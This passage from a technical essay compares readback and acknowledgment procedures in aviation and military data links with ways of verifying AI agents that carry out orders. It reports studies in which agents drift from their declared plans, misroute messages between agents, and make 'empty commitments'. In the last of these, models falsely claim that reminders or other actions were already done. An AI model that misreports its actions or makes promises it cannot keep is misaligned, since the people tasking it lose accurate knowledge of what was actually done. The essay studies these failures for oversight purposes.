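| Officer typed the wrong checkpoint | Exposed if the officer notices | Exposed if the officer notices | A surprising route or distance may alert the officer |

### Why an echo proves receipt at most

A model can copy an order perfectly and still act on a different figure, so an echo shows only that the order was in the model's input when it replied. The harness already records this, and its record is stronger evidence than the echo because a model may tidy text as it copies, turning a garbled "Ceder" into "Cedar".

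The closest measurement of how well AI models preserve a whole order, and not just its words, comes from air traffic control. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 500 transmissions by American and European controllers. Working controllers marked the actions in each transmission, such as a climb, and the items, such as the call sign, the altitude and any condition. The models then had to extract the same information. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 did best. It scored 0.74 out of 1 for finding individual items, but it recovered every action with all its items in only 44 percent of transmissions. With rules and worked examples added to the input, the best result from any model was 61 percent.

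Some of these failures were formatting errors. A model might keep the number of a heading but put it in a neighbouring item, which the strict scoring counted as a miss. The test also didn't include the strongest models available in 2026. But the models often lost the part that made an instruction safe to carry out. An instruction to climb to 35,000 feet after passing a certain point shares most of its words with one to climb to 35,000 feet, but a pilot who misses the condition will climb too early. Any of these models could presumably have repeated both instructions word for word.

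### Code as the checker

Code can compare two sets of fields exactly and with little computation, so it will never overlook a 14 where the order has 40. But it needs the tasker's order as fields too. If the supply officer fills in a form, those fields exist before the agent sees the order. If the officer writes a sentence, something has to turn it into fields. When the agent does that itself, the code compares the agent's reading of the order with itself and finds a match even if the agent misread the order.

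Code is bad at checking readbacks when the wording varies. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of checking pilots' readbacks on 1,140 exchanges from Chinese air traffic control. Each checker had to label a reply as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a readback at all. Hand-written text rules chose the right label in 26 percent of cases. Labeling every reply correct would have scored 48 percent, because 547 replies were correct. Pilots shorten and reorder what they repeat, and rules that compare text can't separate harmless changes from dangerous ones.

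That is less of a problem with an agent, because a harness can require it to answer in fixed fields and reject an answer that doesn't fit. Code can also check the fields against records that neither the officer nor the agent wrote for this order. It can look up Cedar in the list of checkpoints, or compare the planned route with a map on which Highway 6 and Route Amber are the same road, but it can't detect that the officer meant local time.

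### A second model as the checker

A second language model can compare an order with its readback when both are in ordinary language. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the two aviation studies, in which models checked what pilots had said.

Chang and colleagues built 1,000 readbacks from controllers' real instructions. They inserted an error in 700 of them, such as a wrong altitude, a different aircraft's call sign or a missing condition. The other 300 were correct, though some contained filler words or an unusual way of giving a number. Six models without special instructions scored between 71 and 79 percent, little better than the 70 percent a checker would get by rejecting everything. Three small models that the researchers trained on similar examples scored 93 to 95 percent.

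The models also had to rate how serious each error was. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same accuracy before training, but GPT-4o mini rated the risk too low in 46 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for Qwen-Plus. A tasker who chose a checker by accuracy alone could easily pick the one that underrates dangerous errors.

Accuracy also counts missed errors and false alarms together. The most accurate trained model judged 54 of the 1,000 readbacks wrongly. If all 54 were missed errors, it missed 8 percent of the bad readbacks. If all were false alarms, it rejected 18 percent of the good ones. The models were also worse at catching a missing condition than a wrong number or call sign. A ban on a route is similar to a condition, so checkers of military orders may well be weakest at catching a missing ban.

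Deng and colleagues started from transcripts of real radio traffic and, because errors are rare, made most of their faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. In their checker, a small classifier trained on about 2,500 exchanges first proposes a label. Software then finds similar past exchanges and gives them to a language model, Qwen3-14B, as examples. The model lists what the controller asked for and what the pilot repeated, then decides on the label.

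The whole system chose the right label in 91 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for the small classifier alone and 74 percent for the system without the classifier. With neither the classifier nor any examples, the model scored 48 percent. This equals the share of correct readbacks to the second decimal, which suggests that the model accepted every readback. A general model that a tasker asks to "check this readback" may do much the same, although newer models are probably better.

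The system also proposes a corrected readback whenever it finds a fault. It missed about 5 percent of the readbacks that contained a wrong item and corrected the rest. The controllers in the tape studies missed a third or more of such errors, but the software had the easier task of reading clean transcripts made by trained staff. An agent's readback is already text, so the software's advantage would carry over better to agents than to radio.

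The published scores imply that the system wrongly flagged at most 14 percent of correct readbacks. It mislabelled 102 exchanges, 24 of which contained a wrong item, so at most 78 were false alarms. The true rate is probably lower, but even a small one would be a nuisance on a real frequency, where more than 99 percent of readbacks are correct. In 1,000 readbacks with 10 errors, a checker that catches 95 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct readbacks would raise about 10 true alarms and 50 false ones.

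False alarms are less disruptive with an agent because the harness can return a doubtful readback for another attempt and involve the tasker only if the disagreement remains. This is easier when the checker names the faulty item. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, a controller ordered a turn to heading 330 and the pilot read back 30. The small classifier passed the readback, but the language model identified the heading as the problem. By contrast, the controller at Kennedy repeated an entire instruction without telling the pilot which item was wrong.

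Neither study covers the supply officer's problem, where the readback can match the order and still be wrong. A second model that receives the same order may also take 0600 as UTC, particularly if it has the same instructions about the dispatch software. To reduce the risk, the second model can write its own field readback without seeing the agent's, and code can compare the two. If they differ, the order is probably ambiguous and the officer should settle it. The officer learns much less from a match, because both models may have made the same assumption.

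### A person as the checker

Only the tasker knows what they meant, so only they can catch every kind of misreading. In Ji and colleagues' system, the operator must confirm a plan before anything runs. The operator sees a short summary of the plan and the code that will control the drones, and can also open the model's reasoning. If the operator rejects the plan, the model treats the objection as a constraint and writes a new plan.

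Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, tried this system and three others in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials. Compared with traditional command interfaces, it cut task completion time by about 64 percent, raised the success rate by 7 percent and lowered operators' ratings of their workload by 43 percent. These figures are good evidence that operators liked working this way and got more done, but they don't measure how often an operator caught a wrong plan or confirmed one without noticing the error.

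Air traffic controllers miss errors partly because almost all the readbacks they hear are correct, and a person who confirms an agent's readbacks all day will probably miss errors for the same reason. A harness could help by marking the entries that the agent inferred. In the supply order, "40" and "Cedar" come from the officer's text, but the agent added "UTC". Simple code could detect this and highlight "UTC", so that the officer first checks the entry most likely to be wrong.

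### Whether the agent does what it read back

A correct readback is useful only if the agent then acts on it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this on four sets of civilian tasks with three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. In one arrangement, the model wrote a plan and the harness placed it in the input of an ordinary agent loop, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. Software counted the plan as kept only if it could match every practical step to one of the agent's actions, in the planned order, with other actions allowed in between.

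Agents kept their plans in roughly 22 to 45 percent of runs on ALFWorld (chores in a simulated home), Mind2Web (tasks on websites) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Gemma kept its plan in only 12 percent of the software repairs, which is below the range in the paper's abstract. On WebArena, another set of website tasks, agents kept their plans in 42 to 68 percent of runs. Oota and colleagues attribute the better result to shorter plans, but in their table, WebArena plans are about as long as the others.

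Agents kept long plans least often. On the household tasks, they kept 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If Qwen had kept each step with the same probability throughout, its rate would have fallen from 37 percent for four or five steps to about 23 percent for six or seven, but it fell to 10 percent. Gemma's rate fell from 50 to 5 percent, when the expected rate on the same assumption was 36 percent. Only DeepSeek's decline was about as steep as expected.

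These percentages are rough because people evidently differ on what keeping a plan means. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 1 is perfect, and the software agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

In one of the published runs, the plan was to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, and it listed two places to look for the tomato. The agent found none in the fridge and sensibly followed the plan by taking one from the countertop. It heated the tomato but then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. None of its 20 listed actions went near the garbage can, so the task failed. For the supply officer, a truck stopping for fuel at a different depot is a harmless departure from the plan, but a truck turning onto Route Amber is a harmful one.

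Oota and colleagues then replaced the ordinary loop with executors, programs that take the agent through a plan in a set way. One follows a fixed plan, and another revises the remaining steps after each result. A third, which they call hierarchical, divides the task into smaller goals and gives each to a separate worker. The search executor has the model write several plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a model judge pick the best attempt. The table shows DeepSeek's success rates.

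| How DeepSeek worked | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Plan in the input only | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Steps revised after each result | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search | 0.92 | 0.40 |

With the best executor for each kind of task, success rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the software repairs. Most of these gains don't come from holding the agent to one accepted plan. Search reached 0.92 with about three attempts at each task, each from a fresh start. That method wouldn't work for a supply officer delivering water, who can't try three routes, keep the best delivery and undo the others.

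The fixed plan is closest to a readback that a tasker has accepted. Enforcing it raised DeepSeek's success only from 0.48 to 0.56 on the household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.37 on the software repairs. Gemma, the weakest model, gained much more, rising from 0.15 to about 0.52 on the household tasks and from 0.13 to 0.25 on the software repairs. An enforced plan seems to help most when the model can't stay on task by itself.

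The hierarchical executor succeeded in 84 percent of the household tasks, although DeepSeek completed every planned step in only 37 percent of them, so many of the steps were evidently unnecessary. This suggests that a tasker should hold an agent strictly to a few things, such as the quantity, the deadline and the banned road, and let it drop or reorder the rest.

Oota and colleagues also had a separate model score the written plans for the household tasks before the outcomes were known. The scores barely predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the best-rated plans came from the ordinary loop, which succeeded about half the time. A tasker can use a plan readback to check whether the agent has misunderstood the order, but a plan that reads well is weak evidence that the agent will complete the job.

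### Running the accepted object

In the ordinary loop, the model writes the order twice, once in the readback and again in the tool call, and the two can differ. A harness can prevent this by storing the accepted readback as a record and filling in the tool call from that record. The dispatch software then receives the same 40 cases that the officer accepted.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, built a system of this kind for pairs of agents in Minecraft. In one task, one agent sees an order for a crafting table, and the other sees which of them must make it. One agent writes a proposal in a compact formal notation that lists its own steps and those it asks its partner to take. Code checks that the two sets of steps fit together, for example that one agent hands over as many planks as the other expects. The software turns the agreed steps into game actions and afterwards inspects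 the agents' inventories and the chests. When a request is complete, code alone can carry out the partner's part, so no model rewrites it.

The software almost always did what the agents had agreed to. In runs that began with written descriptions of the task, 2,198 attempts failed after an agreement. In 2,181 of these, the agents carried out the wrong assignment as agreed, and the other 17 failed during execution. In another test, one agent received misleading feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 agreements and fulfilled all of them, but none of the 480 trials completed the original task.

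Running the accepted object nearly eliminates the gap between plan and action, so any error in the object carries through to the result. An ordinary agent that accepts a wrong plan may still deviate from it, or notice a problem and recover by luck. With this design, the check before acceptance has to catch the mistake. In the supply order, software that executed the accepted fields exactly would deliver the water at 0900 every time unless somebody had noticed the time zone problem.

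How often the accepted object is wrong depends on the model that interprets the description. Zhu and colleagues tried several on 640 new descriptions. The simplest method chose the right assignment in 82 percent of cases, a small model running locally in 96 percent, and a hosted DeepSeek model in almost all. But each method chose between only two assignments, and an officer's sentence can have many more than two readings.

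Long plans also did well in this system, unlike in the ordinary loop. On kinds of task the small model had not seen in training, pairs that agreed on several steps at once succeeded 98 percent of the time, against 91 percent for pairs that agreed on one step at a time. The software held the agents to the agreement, so a longer plan gave them fewer chances to go wrong. However, the game worlds stayed the same during each run, and the researchers did not measure how much work it takes to revise a long agreement when circumstances change, as when a supply route changes several times in a night.

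Ji and colleagues apply the same idea to drones. The code that the operator confirms is the code that runs, and they claim that this completely removes the risk of the model introducing errors during execution. That is true of errors that would arise after confirmation, but an operator in a hurry will mostly read the summary, which the model wrote separately from the code. If the summary has a drone searching the north side of a building and the code sends it to the south side, an operator who relies on the summary will approve the south-side search without knowing it.

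The supply officer's harness could avoid this by producing the display from the stored record, so that the officer reads the same quantity, place, deadline and ban that the dispatch software will use. The agent could plan the details, and code would check each route against the map before a truck moved. If the bridge on Birch closed at midnight, the agent could choose another road without asking, as long as the truck still reached Cedar by 0600 local time and stayed off Amber. If no such road existed, it would have to send the officer a new readback with a later deadline. Whether it would do so at midnight depends on how reliably an agent carries out a commitment to act later, which is a separate problem.

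## Coded replies on data links and in agent protocols

After accepting an agent's readback, a supply officer still needs to know what happens to the order. A reply in ordinary words can combine several claims, as "Understood, done" does. Data links, which pass messages between computers instead of by voice, use a short list of fixed replies. Each has a limited meaning, and some come from a machine while others need a person.

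### Replies between controllers and pilots

In controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), the controller sends an instruction such as CLIMB TO FL370 (about 37,000 feet), and the crew reads it on a cockpit display and selects a reply. FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, a section of its order to controllers, defines the replies. WILCO and ROGER mean what they do on the radio. UNABLE means the crew cannot comply, and STANDBY means they will answer shortly. WILCO and UNABLE close the message, but STANDBY leaves it open.

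The type of message determines which replies the crew can choose. An instruction takes WILCO or UNABLE, a yes-or-no question takes AFFIRM or NEGATIVE, and an advisory takes ROGER. A pilot therefore can't answer a climb instruction with "roger", as pilots on the tower tapes often did with spoken instructions. The FAA also bars controllers from putting control instructions in free text, because the only correct reply to free text is ROGER. A crew that received an instruction that way would have no coded reply to refuse it.

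The aircraft can also reply automatically, before the crew has seen the message. On the data link that European centres use, this reply is called the logical acknowledgment. It tells the controller that the aircraft's system received and processed the message and found it fit to display, according to *ATC Data Link Operational Guidance in support of DLS Regulation No 29/2009*, issued in 2012 by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The EU has since replaced that regulation, but *CS ACNS.B.DLS.B1.020 Data Link Services*, from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, still refers readers to the guidance. On an older system, common over the oceans and in the United States, the network reports only that the message reached the aircraft, not that the crew can see it. Neither signal shows that a pilot has looked at the screen.

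A message can contain up to five instructions or questions, and the crew normally gives one reply to all of them. If a controller tells a crew to climb to FL370 and keep their present speed, WILCO accepts both. A crew that can climb but can't hold the speed has to send UNABLE to the whole message and then explain. One code also can't describe an order whose parts are at different stages, such as the staff officer's convoy order, so a harness should give each part its own code.

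### Matching a reply to its order

Each message has a number, and a reply also includes the number of the message it answers. Suppose a crew asks to climb to FL350, and the aircraft numbers the request 8. The controller replies STANDBY in message 12, which refers to 8. The clearance to climb, with a request to report reaching the level, is message 13 and also refers to 8. The crew closes the clearance by replying WILCO in message 9, which refers to 13. When the aircraft levels off, the crew sends MAINTAINING FL350 as message 10, which refers to no earlier message because the clearance is already closed.

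The system links the promise to the order but leaves the controller to match the completion report to the order. This is easy for a controller, because an aircraft has only one altitude to report. A tasker with 30 open orders among several agents would find it harder, so a harness should put the order's number on both the promise and the completion report.

Timers deal with replies that don't arrive. EUROCONTROL explains that the controller's system runs one timer for the automatic acknowledgment and another for the crew's answer. The aircraft starts its own timer when it alerts the crew, and this normally expires before the controller's timer for the crew's answer. The aircraft then closes the message and sends ERROR, so the controller doesn't have to infer from silence that no answer is coming.

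The aircraft also checks the age of each message and warns the crew about old ones or rejects them. An old clearance is dangerous because the controller may have since given the airspace to another flight. Mumford (2018), in *New CPDLC procedure on the NAT*, reported that ICAO wanted North Atlantic centres to send every arriving aircraft a maximum delay in seconds, which the pilot would enter so that the avionics ignored any older message. Only Iceland's centre had adopted the procedure then. An order to an agent can likewise include an expiry time, after which the harness can refuse to pass it on.

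### Military codes

Tactical data links carry formatted messages between aircraft, ships and ground units. MIL-STD-2045-47001, a public US standard for messages on combat radio nets, includes a code for each stage of an order. "Machine receipt" means the receiving computer accepted the message, and "cannot process" means it could not. "Operator acknowledge" means a person has seen the message. The operator can then send "will comply", "cannot comply" or "have complied", usually shortened to WILCO, CANTCO and HAVCO. Public descriptions of Link 16, the main NATO data link for aircraft, use the same three abbreviations. The sender can ask for the machine receipt and the operator's answer separately. A refusal can include a reason, such as a shortage of fuel or ammunition.

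HAVCO means "done", for which voice procedure has no fixed word. A commander with 20 outstanding orders can sort them by code and see which units have promised to act but not yet reported acting. HAVCO is still only the operator's claim, and the commander needs another source to confirm it.

### Codes for software agents

Software agents had coded replies long before language models. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) traces them to KQML, a language of the early 1990s whose messages had types such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), drew on speech-act theory, which treats utterances such as requests and promises as actions.

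FIPA's request protocol of 2002 defines how one agent asks another to do something. The receiving agent answers "refuse" or "agree". If it agrees, it must later send "failure", "inform-done", or "inform-result", the last of which also returns what the action produced. It can answer "not-understood" at any point. An agent may leave out "agree" if the job is quick, and then the sender's only reply is "inform-done". That saves a message, but the sender loses the chance to stop an agent that has accepted the wrong job.

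Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. Version 1.0 of its specification gives each task one of eight states. "Submitted" means that the receiving agent has acknowledged the task, and "working" means that the agent is processing it. "Input required" and "authentication required" mean that the agent has paused until the other side provides what it needs. A task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and an agent can reject a task after starting work on it.

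None of these states means that the agent has promised to carry out the order. "Working" suggests that the agent has accepted the order, but an agent can also start work on an order it has misread. A supply officer who sees "working" can't tell whether the agent has accepted the ban on Route Amber, so the harness would have to get that answer in a separate message.

| System | Code | Who issues it | What it claims |
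|---|---|---|---|
| CPDLC | Delivery receipt | Network | Received by the aircraft |
| CPDLC | Logical acknowledgment | Software | Received and fit to display |
| CPDLC | ROGER or STANDBY | Operator | Received |
| CPDLC | WILCO | Operator | Received, understood, will comply |
| CPDLC | UNABLE | Operator | Received, will not comply |
| CPDLC | MAINTAINING (level) | Operator | Carried out |
| Tactical data link | Machine receipt | Software | Received |
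| Tactical data link | Operator acknowledge | Operator | Received and seen by a person |
| Tactical data link | WILCO | Operator | Received, will comply; understanding implied |
| Tactical data link | CANTCO | Operator | Received, will not comply |
| Tactical data link | HAVCO | Operator | Carried out |
| FIPA | Agree | Software | Received, will comply; understanding implied |
| FIPA | Refuse | Software | Received, will not comply |
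| FIPA | Inform-done | Software | Carried out |
| Agent2Agent | Submitted | Software | Received |
| Agent2Agent | Working | Software | Received; promise implied |
| Agent2Agent | Rejected | Software | Received, will not comply |
| Agent2Agent | Completed | Software | Carried out |

None of the codes in the table means that the action had its intended effect. An aircraft can report that it is maintaining FL350 and still be too close to another aircraft.

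An AI agent's software can set a task's state to "submitted" when the task arrives, which records something that happened. But if a developer has the code set "completed" whenever the model stops calling tools and writes a final message, the state only repeats the model's claim. The section on completion reports covers how often such claims are false. The state and the message can also disagree. Sander and colleagues examined nine protocols and found that all the agent-to-agent ones allow hybrid payloads, which can combine free text with structured data. If the state is "completed" but the text mentions a truck that has not left, the harness should keep the order open.

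### Why acknowledgments never give certainty

An acknowledgment can get lost just as an order can. The standard illustration is the two generals problem, which the database researcher Jim Gray named in 1978. Two allied armies camp on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture on the way. One general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack unless he knows the message arrived. The other confirms, but now he needs to know his confirmation arrived.

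Adding more confirmations doesn't help. Suppose a plan with a fixed number of messages guaranteed that the generals attacked together or not at all. The general who sends the last message gets no answer to it, so he must attack whether or not it arrives. The other general must then attack even if the last message never reaches him, or the first would attack alone. The plan would therefore work without the last message. The same argument removes each remaining message in turn, so the generals would attack at dawn without exchanging any messages.

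A tasker usually needs less than the generals do. The supply officer needs the truck to leave once and needs to find out in reasonable time whether it did, but doesn't have to act at the same instant as the agent. ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2013) sets a similarly modest standard, under which an exchange is complete when the person who started it is confident that it is. It also sets a maximum time, after which that person must switch to another procedure.

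A sender that hears no reply can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost. Suppose that a link loses one message in ten, at random. Out of every 100 orders, 10 are lost and another 9 arrive but their replies are lost, so the sender hears nothing 19 times. If the sender tries three times and still hears nothing, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one copy of the order arrived. But real losses tend to come together, for example when a radio fails or someone jams it, and then all three copies may be lost.

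Under air traffic control rules, if a crew doesn't answer a clearance to climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, the controller keeps other aircraft out of the airspace reserved for the climb and calls the crew by voice. This is safe whether or not the aircraft has started to climb. By the same reasoning, a supply officer who hears nothing after ordering a truck should not promise it to another unit or tell Cedar that the water is coming.

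### Repeating an order safely

When a reply doesn't arrive, the natural response is to send the order again. If the first copy did arrive, the agent may send another 40 cases of water. An order number prevents this. The receiving software keeps a list of the numbers it has carried out and answers a repeated number with the original reply, without acting again, so the sender can repeat the order as often as necessary.

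The sender has to use the same number each time it retries an order. A model that writes its own retry may invent a new one, so the harness should assign the number once, when the tasker accepts the order. An agent's order log also needs numbers that never repeat. CPDLC has only 64 for each direction of a connection, and some systems reuse a number as soon as its exchange closes, which works when a controller has a few open messages with each aircraft. Agent2Agent gives every message an identifier and lets the receiving agent use it to detect duplicates but doesn't require it to, so a tasker should not assume that an unfamiliar agent will ignore a repeated order.

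The receiver also needs to know the sequence of the orders, so that it can reject one that is older than the last change. This applies even to orders that seem safe to repeat without a number. "Set Convoy 12's departure to 0400" gives the same result however often it arrives, unlike "move the departure an hour earlier". But if the officer then changes the departure to 0500 and a delayed copy of the first order arrives afterwards, the departure goes back to 0400.

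The software can still repeat an action if it crashes after sending the truck but before recording the order number, because it will send another truck when the order comes in again. A database can avoid this for its own records by saving the change and the order number in a single step, so that either both are saved or neither is. It can't do this for actions outside the database, like sending a truck or an email. Before repeating such an action, the harness should look for evidence of the first one, such as an entry in the gate log or the mail server's record.

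Cancelling an order poses the same problem as giving one. The FAA lets a controller cancel an open data link clearance only after the pilot has acknowledged a replacement by voice. If the original had several parts, the controller must restate the whole clearance so the pilot doesn't have to work out which parts still apply. A tasker who withdraws part of an agent's order could usefully do the same.

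### Messages to the wrong agent

Order numbers help only when the order reaches the right receiver. In aircraft systems, the checks for this are mostly automatic. Before a ground centre can open a connection, its system compares the identity that the aircraft sends with the flight plan, and "ABC3" does not match "ABC003". Only one centre at a time can give an aircraft instructions by data link. If another tries, the aircraft automatically answers NOT CURRENT DATA AUTHORITY. In systems of AI agents, by contrast, a model often decides whom to write to.

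*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tested how well models do this. It gave each of 25 agents an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. To finish, an agent had to get its message to whoever held its key and get the decrypted text back. Agents could write only to their direct neighbours, so most messages had to pass through others. Every agent had the full map of the network and knew who held its key. The network never lost or changed a message, so every error came from the models.

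The agents were arranged in a chain, a ring, a star around one central agent, or two groups whose members could write only to the other group. A message counted as misrouted if an agent sent it off the shortest path. In a chain, that meant passing it in the wrong direction. The table gives results for seven of the eleven models on the chain, using messages with fixed fields.

| Model | Misrouted | Requests dropped | Duplicates | Agents that finished |
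|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40% | 0.8% | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% | 2.6% | 16% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.4% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.1% | 0% | 45% | 91% |

Small errors add up over a long route. In the chain, a message and its answer needed about 25 transmissions on average. If each transmission were equally likely to fail, Gemma's 85 percent would correspond to a failure rate of only about 0.65 percent per transmission. In the star, where a round trip took at most four transmissions, all of Gemma's agents finished. An order relayed through several agents is therefore riskier than one sent directly to the unit, even if each agent seems reliable.

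The two gpt-oss models failed for a different reason. They could not send several messages in one turn, so when two requests arrived together they handled one and discarded the other. Automatic receipts would have correctly confirmed that both requests had arrived, and the sender would have discovered the loss only when a timer ran out without an answer.

Fixed fields did not reliably help the models. Free text raised average success for seven models and lowered it for four. With fixed fields, GLM-5.2 sent about twice as many messages as the chain required, because 45 percent were duplicates. With free text it repeated almost nothing, and 96 percent of its agents finished. The codes in this section make a reply's meaning clear to the receiver, but they don't help a model send it to the right place.

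In their main experiments, Kostromin and colleagues ran each arrangement only three times with each model and left out the leading American companies' closed models, which may do better. The messages were also artificial. In a headquarters, the harder question is often which of two escort units the officer meant. The harness can copy the recipient from the order the officer accepted, so the model does not have to choose it. It can also work out the route in code, as the researchers did to score the test.

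### Seeing what the pilot set

Controllers in busy airspace can see what altitude a crew has selected without relying on anyone's reply. Mode S radar queries aircraft individually, and each aircraft's transponder answers with data from the cockpit systems, including the selected altitude, which is the level the crew has dialled into the autopilot's control panel. It can appear on the controller's screen soon after the crew turns the knob, often before the aircraft has climbed far.

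Displaying the pilot's selected altitude on the controller's screen would have helped the controller who cleared an aircraft to 10,000 feet and missed the pilot's readback of 13,000. If the pilot had set the altitude he read back, the screen would have shown 13,000, and software could have flagged the difference from the clearance. The display also reveals when a pilot reads back the right altitude but sets a different one, which a readback cannot catch. The controller then asks the pilot to check the selected level and repeats the cleared one.

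The selected altitude shows what the crew set, which is not always what the aircraft will do. A pilot flying by hand may ignore it, and the flight computer may level off earlier to meet a published restriction. On final approach, crews normally set the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing, so a mismatch there is no cause for alarm. If the altimeter has the wrong pressure setting, the aircraft can level off at the selected altitude and still be at the wrong height. Some aircraft don't transmit the selected altitude. And if the controller cleared the wrong altitude and typed it into the system, the clearance, the readback and the selected altitude will all agree.

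The nearest equivalent for the supply officer is the entry in the dispatch software. After the agent answers "will comply", the officer can look up the truck, its load and its departure time before it leaves. Like the selected altitude, the entry doesn't prove that the truck will go. If the software has no field for banned roads, the entry also won't show the ban on Route Amber, so the officer would have to check the route separately.

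## Whether an AI agent's promise to comply holds

The tasker has only the agent's promise about what it will do later, such as whether it will warn the staff officer at 0330 if the escort is missing. The dispatch entry and the movement table don't show this.

### What "agree" commits an agent to

Computer scientists were already arguing about such promises in the 1990s. FIPA defined the reply "agree" in its request protocol to mean that the sender intends to carry out the action under the stated conditions. An agent that sends "agree" without that intention misuses the word, but the receiver can't find that out, especially when a different company wrote the sender's software.

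Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, thought this made the definition unusable. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh pointed out that most applications bring together agents built by different people, and nobody can reliably determine what all of them believe and intend. Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, proposed defining messages by the interactions between agents instead. An "agree" message then creates a public commitment. The sender owes the receiver an action, and anyone with a record of the messages and later events can tell whether the sender carried it out.

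*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) developed the idea further. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and gives a commitment six parts. For the 0330 warning, the debtor is the agent and the creditor is the staff officer. The condition is that the escort is not in place by 0330, and the action is to warn the officer. The fifth part is the deadline, which the officer's order left out. A warning at 0359 would be almost useless, so the officer should have asked for one by, say, 0335. The sixth is how the commitment can end early, for example if the officer cancels the convoy.

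A tasker is better off with a public commitment than with the older definition, because a language model's statement about its own intentions is only another claim. If the tasker could be sure of the agent's intention, the older definition would give a reason to expect the action. A public commitment only lets the tasker judge afterwards whether the agent kept it, and its main test comes at 0335, when little time remains to find another escort.

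### Promises that nothing can carry out

Some promises can be tested much earlier. An agent in a basic harness runs only when a message arrives. If the staff officer sends the order at 2200 and goes to bed, the agent will not run again before morning. If it replies "I'll warn you at 0330," anyone who knows how the harness works can tell at 2200 that the promise is false.

Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or harness can carry out. They distinguish three causes. In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running when the action is due, as with the 0330 warning. In a capability failure, no tool can perform the action, as when the agent promises to text the officer but can't send texts. In an agentive failure, the agent promises that somebody else will act, for example "the escort commander will call you",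 but has no way to task that person.

If the harness has a scheduler, the agent can keep the same promise, but only by using the scheduler. The promise is anchored if the agent calls the right tool in the same turn, for example to set an alarm for 0330, and unanchored if it only writes that it will send the warning. The officer can check which it is by looking in the scheduler, as with the truck's entry in the dispatch software.

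Tang and colleagues measured how often models make promises of these kinds. They wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder, a callback or a summary the next morning. They ran the requests in five setups: one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three that each added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to a human team. Every tool returned a prepared result, so no real reminders were sent.

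The study counted a reply as a failure if it contained an empty or unanchored promise or reported an action that had not happened. Four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) failed in 45.9 percent of replies when they had no tools and no description of their limits. Most of these failures were empty promises, but 8.7 percent of all replies claimed the job was already done, as in "Done! I've set a reminder." The failure rate fell to 14.8 percent with a scheduler, 23.7 percent with the human team and 28.8 percent with memory.

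GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in 4.4 percent of replies without tools. In most of these failures it said that it couldn't do what the user asked, and it never claimed an action that hadn't happened in any of its 5,860 replies. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Still, the gap is wide enough that a tasker should expect much more trouble from a small model running on a laptop in a vehicle than from a leading model in a data centre.

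The 45.9 percent figure is probably too high. When people labelled a sample of the replies, they confirmed only 69 percent of the failures that the automatic checker had flagged. The checker often mistook a refusal or a question for an empty promise. Discounting all the flagged failures that people would reject leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5 percent. Just over half of the requests also came from templates, which produced more failures than requests from real users. The models failed on 52 percent of the templated requests, compared with 26 percent of those taken from voice-assistant commands.

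Empty promises used to be rare outside the laboratory. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, when the assistant had no tools, Tang and colleagues estimated at most 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies, and a human check suggested the true number was closer to 0.4. Few people asked a chatbot to do something later, but military taskers routinely ask for this, since many orders include "report when" or "warn me if".

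The agent's role also affects what it promises. In half of the runs, the model was told that it was a customer support agent for a utility company. Without tools, it failed less often in this role, in 30.6 percent of replies. But 27.3 percent of its promises committed a colleague or a team to act, compared with 1.3 percent for a general assistant. An agent that speaks for a headquarters' operations desk may well do the same, promising that the escort will report in even though nobody has told the escort to.

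### Three ways to get fewer bad promises

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the four small models. The one that needed the least computation added a few sentences of fact to the model's input, for example that it runs only when the user writes and can't act in between. Another added a set of instructions, which they call a capability card, that named the tool to call for a later action and told the model never to promise anything it had not scheduled. The one that needed the most computation ran the checker on every reply and had the model rewrite those that failed.

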